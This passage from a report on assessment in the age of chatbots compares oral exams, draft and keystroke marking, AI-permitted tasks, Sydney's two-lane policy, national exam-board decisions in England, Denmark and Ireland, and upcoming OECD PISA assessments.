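Some evidence, most of it from universities, suggests that oral assessments work. Mark Huxham and colleagues (2012), in *Oral versus written assessments*, randomly assigned 99 biology students to answer the same questions aloud or in writing. Those who answered aloud got higher marks. The researchers found no sign that the oral format disadvantaged particular groups of students, though a study this small could miss a disadvantage for a minority. Students tended to be more nervous about the oral, but many considered it more useful.

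#### Teacher time

Ten minutes each for 120 students takes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. That is the minimum, because students have to come in and out and the teacher has to write notes. The table shows how the total changes:

| Arrangement for 120 students | Teacher hours |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes each, one examiner | 20 |
| The same, plus five minutes each for changeover and notes | 30 |
| Fifteen minutes each in total, two examiners | 60 |
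| Fifteen minutes each in total, one student in five | 6 |

Marking 120 essays at ten minutes each also takes 20 hours, so replacing an essay with an oral need not create more work. Having students defend an essay orally does add work, because the teacher must read the essay as well. Teachers can mark essays in the evening, but students must be present for an oral. Orals for a class of 30 would take five hours of lessons, during which somebody has to teach or supervise the other 29 students.

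Giving oral exams to a random sample of students takes much less time than examining everyone. If a teacher randomly picks one student in five after each of six assignments, each student has a 74% chance of at least one oral exam during the year. That might deter most students from handing in work they do not understand. But the teacher would have better evidence about some students than others, so sampling is more suitable for checking homework than for setting final grades.

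A chatbot could also conduct the exam. In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos at New York University used a voice agent to examine 36 students for about 25 minutes each, for about $15 in total. Of the students who gave feedback, 70% agreed that it tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred it. Before using such a system for grades, a school would need to know whether it handles accents and pauses fairly.

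#### Reliability, anxiety and disability

A ten-minute oral exam has time for only a few questions, so the result depends heavily on luck. Examiners may also mark confident students more generously, ask some students easier follow-up questions, or be influenced by an accent. In the 1960s, the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States dropped its bedside oral exam, in which two examiners often disagreed about the same candidate. Written papers avoid some of these problems because markers don't need to know who the student is.

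Speaking under pressure is also harder for some students than others. A student who stammers, has hearing loss or is still learning the language may seem to know less than they do. Some autistic students find unexpected questions from an examiner very difficult. For other students, including many with dyslexia, talking is easier than writing.

Teachers can reduce these problems with a shared list of questions, a marking guide, recordings that a second teacher can check, and practice before the graded exam. Students who need accommodations can have more time, written questions or another format. These measures take more teacher time, so making the exam fairer increases the 20-hour figure.

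### Marking drafts and the writing process

Teachers can also mark how students reached the final piece. A student might hand in a plan, notes on sources, a first draft and a revision, with a short conversation at each stage. Some writing software can record the whole writing process, including pauses, deletions and pasted text. Scharaschkin wants assessment to include more information about how students are doing "along the way" as well as the final project.

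There is evidence that writing histories can help show whether someone composed an essay or copied it out. Scott Crossley and colleagues (2024) compared people doing each. A computer model could tell the two apart from keystrokes almost every time, because writers pause and revise in ways that copyists don't.

A chatbot can produce a plan, a rough draft and an improved draft as easily as a finished essay. A student can type these in slowly, and software that imitates human typing already exists. Crossley's copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing. Recording every keystroke is also intrusive, and students who plan on paper or use dictation because of a disability may look suspicious when they have done nothing wrong.

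Teachers can partly address this by having students do some stages in class. If students write the plan and the opening paragraph under supervision, the teacher has a sample to compare with the rest. Luckin also recommends the "exit ticket", developed by the history teacher David Owen. At the end of a lesson, students consider what stopped their learning, what new question or idea came up, and what they understood. This takes a few minutes and gives the teacher a record that is hard to outsource, though it is more useful for planning the next lesson than for grading.

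The strongest reason to mark drafts may be that students get feedback while they still have time to use it. This feedback is valuable even if some students get help from a chatbot.

### Tasks in which students may use AI

Another approach is to allow AI and judge how well students use it. Students in a history class might ask a chatbot for the causes of the First World War, check each claim against sources, and submit the chat with their corrections, and the teacher would mark the corrections.

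Mike Perkins, Leon Furze and colleagues developed the widely used AI Assessment Scale. It has five levels, from no AI to unrestricted use, and the teacher chooses one for each task. British University Vietnam tried the scale and reported far fewer AI misconduct cases, a 5.9% rise in average attainment and a 33.3% rise in module pass rates.

These results are weak evidence of better learning. The university compared one period with another, without a randomly chosen control group. Misconduct cases were bound to fall once many uses of AI stopped counting as misconduct, and marks may have risen because AI improved the work.

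The same problem applies to most open tasks. A chatbot can write the critique of its own answer, invent the student's reflections and suggest which corrections will impress the teacher. Schools can deal with this by having students make their corrections in class. Students with paid subscriptions may also get better help, which schools can address by giving everyone the same tool.

Rules that allow some uses of AI but not others are particularly hard to enforce when students work at home. In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argue that rules such as "you may use AI for ideas but not for drafting" only change what teachers tell students. They want structural changes to the task or its conditions, so that enforcement no longer depends on students' honesty.

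### Combining supervised and open tasks

The University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which it adopted as policy in 2025, divides assessments into secure and open ones. In secure assessments, such as supervised exams, orals and practical tests, staff control whether students use AI. In open assessments, students may use AI, and teachers help them use it well. The university does not forbid AI in unsupervised work because it could not enforce the ban.

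Universities would supervise only the most important assessments. An engineering student might have to pass a supervised exam on structures before graduating but complete most design projects with AI. The University of Sydney wants to plan supervised assessments across a whole degree, so that each course does not have to test everything under supervision.

The logic is sound, but no trial has compared students under this system with similar students elsewhere. Marks for open tasks can still hide weak skills if they count for too much. A student who gets 85% in open tasks, thanks mostly to a chatbot, and 35% in a supervised exam averages 60% if the two count equally. A separate pass mark for the secure part prevents this. It also makes that part more stressful, since a student can fail because of one bad day after a year of good work, so students need a fair chance to resit.

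The approach may also be harder to use in schools, because fifteen-year-olds take many subjects with different teachers and a national exam board must be able to compare thousands of schools. But schools could apply a simple version. Homework would be formative, meaning that students do it to learn and get feedback, and it would count for little or nothing in the grade. Supervised work would determine most or all of the grade. This would address Rust's concern about losing formative work.

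If homework carries no marks, students might not do it. Supervised quizzes based on the homework could give them a reason to do it, and quizzes are also a form of retrieval practice.

### What exam systems have decided

In July, Dyson (2026), *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reported that plans for written coursework would face "far more scrutiny" in England's reformed qualifications. Exams already dominate GCSEs and A levels there, but coursework still counts for 20% of A levels in history and English literature. On 18 November, Ofqual published Bauckham (2026), *Letter to awarding organisations about misuse of AI and wearable technology*, which covers AI in non-exam assessment.

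In England, the government's curriculum and assessment review recommended in November 2025 that exams remain the main form of assessment at 16, but that students spend at least 10% less time sitting them. If coursework also shrinks, grades will depend more on exams even though students spend less time taking them.

Denmark's education ministry has introduced oral defences of written work in upper secondary schools, in which students have to explain the work's content, arguments, methods and conclusions. According to InternetUA, other Danish proposals include monitoring screens during written exams, restricting internet access and having students do more supervised writing at school.

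In May 2025, Denmark's education ministry also announced a trial for 2026 in which students at some schools could use chatbots during the hour they have to prepare for the oral English exam. Students still have to speak to the examiner without the chatbot, so there is less risk than with a take-home essay that they will be graded on the chatbot's work.

Ireland has moved towards assessing more work outside the exam hall. Since September 2025, students starting several revised Leaving Certificate subjects, including biology, chemistry and physics, have had to complete a project or other component worth at least 40% of the marks. The aim is to reduce the pressure of final exams and assess a wider range of skills. Teachers' unions objected partly because of AI, since teachers have to confirm that the work is the student's own. The first of these students will take their final exams in 2027,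 so it is too early to compare the results with those of England or Denmark.

Some of these plans would require moving exams onto computers, which also has risks. Technical faults in digital marking affected Portugal's 2026 national exams, and the authorities later raised 11,496 students' grades to correct the errors.

### Whether unaided performance is still the right thing to measure

All of the supervised methods are based on the idea that schools should find out what students can do without a chatbot. Luckin agrees that this matters but thinks exams that test only this are "certifying the skill of working without the tools they will use every day". She argues that returning entirely to the exams of 1995 would postpone the problem and narrow what schools value.

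The argument for letting students use chatbots in assessments is strongest for routine tasks. Few employers care whether an accountant can do long division on paper, and they may soon feel the same about writing a standard letter unaided. A student who can direct a chatbot, spot its mistakes and improve its work has a useful skill that a handwritten essay does not measure.

Others reply that this skill depends on knowledge. Scharaschkin points out that students who know less can reliably delegate less to AI, because they are less able to judge whether an answer is reasonable. For example, someone who has never learned how vaccines work cannot tell a good explanation from a plausible wrong one. On this view, unaided tests measure knowledge that students need even if they will always have a chatbot.

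It is unclear how much that argument will matter as AI improves. In 2026, leading models answer most school-level questions correctly, so a student has fewer errors to catch than in 2023. The remaining errors may be harder to spot and take more knowledge to recognize. Or students may do well by trusting the chatbot, and checking its answers will add little to their results. Bauckham's objection would still apply, because he thinks young people should develop their own minds whether or not a machine can do the task.

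Testing students on work done with a chatbot also has a practical weakness, because a good enough tool makes everyone's work look alike. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks and found that ChatGPT raised the average quality of the work and narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. An exam that let weaker students catch up like this would be less useful to universities deciding whom to admit. Aided exams would need tasks that are too hard for the chatbot alone, and exam boards would have to keep replacing those tasks as chatbots improve.

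Schools have faced a smaller version of this dispute over calculators. In GCSE mathematics in England, students take one paper without a calculator and two with one. This compromise works because the non-calculator paper covers skills that students need in order to use a calculator sensibly. It is much harder to decide which writing and reasoning skills they need in order to use a chatbot sensibly, and the answer is probably different for a 10-year-old and a university student.

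### What the OECD will test next

Students take PISA's science test unaided, so the gap between chatbot users and non-users doesn't measure how well either group works with a chatbot. The OECD has begun to test some related skills.

The OECD's Learning in the Digital World assessment, which students took as part of PISA 2025, measures how well they learn and solve problems with digital tools. Students build a solution using resources such as simulations and simple programming blocks, and they can consult examples and improve their work as they go. The assessment records their steps as well as the result, so it comes closer than an ordinary test to marking the process, though it does not give students a general-purpose chatbot.

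The first results cover computational problem solving, which includes breaking a complex problem into smaller steps. According to the OECD, almost two-thirds of students in OECD countries reached the relevant proficiency level, but only half of all students reached both that level and basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. At least one student in eight could therefore solve problems with digital tools despite being weak in a core subject. The full results, due in May 2027, may show how students who often use chatbots for schoolwork learn something new.

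In April 2027 the OECD will also publish its Foreign Language Assessment, which tests English, including speaking. It could give exam boards some evidence on how to assess speech on a large scale, although speaking a language is different from defending an argument.

The next round of PISA, in 2029, will include a new assessment of media and AI literacy. The OECD plans to test whether students can judge the credibility of content and use AI effectively and responsibly in a simulated online environment with search results, social media and generative AI tools. The results, which are unlikely before 2030, would give countries their first large comparison of a skill that Luckin and Scharaschkin want schools to assess.
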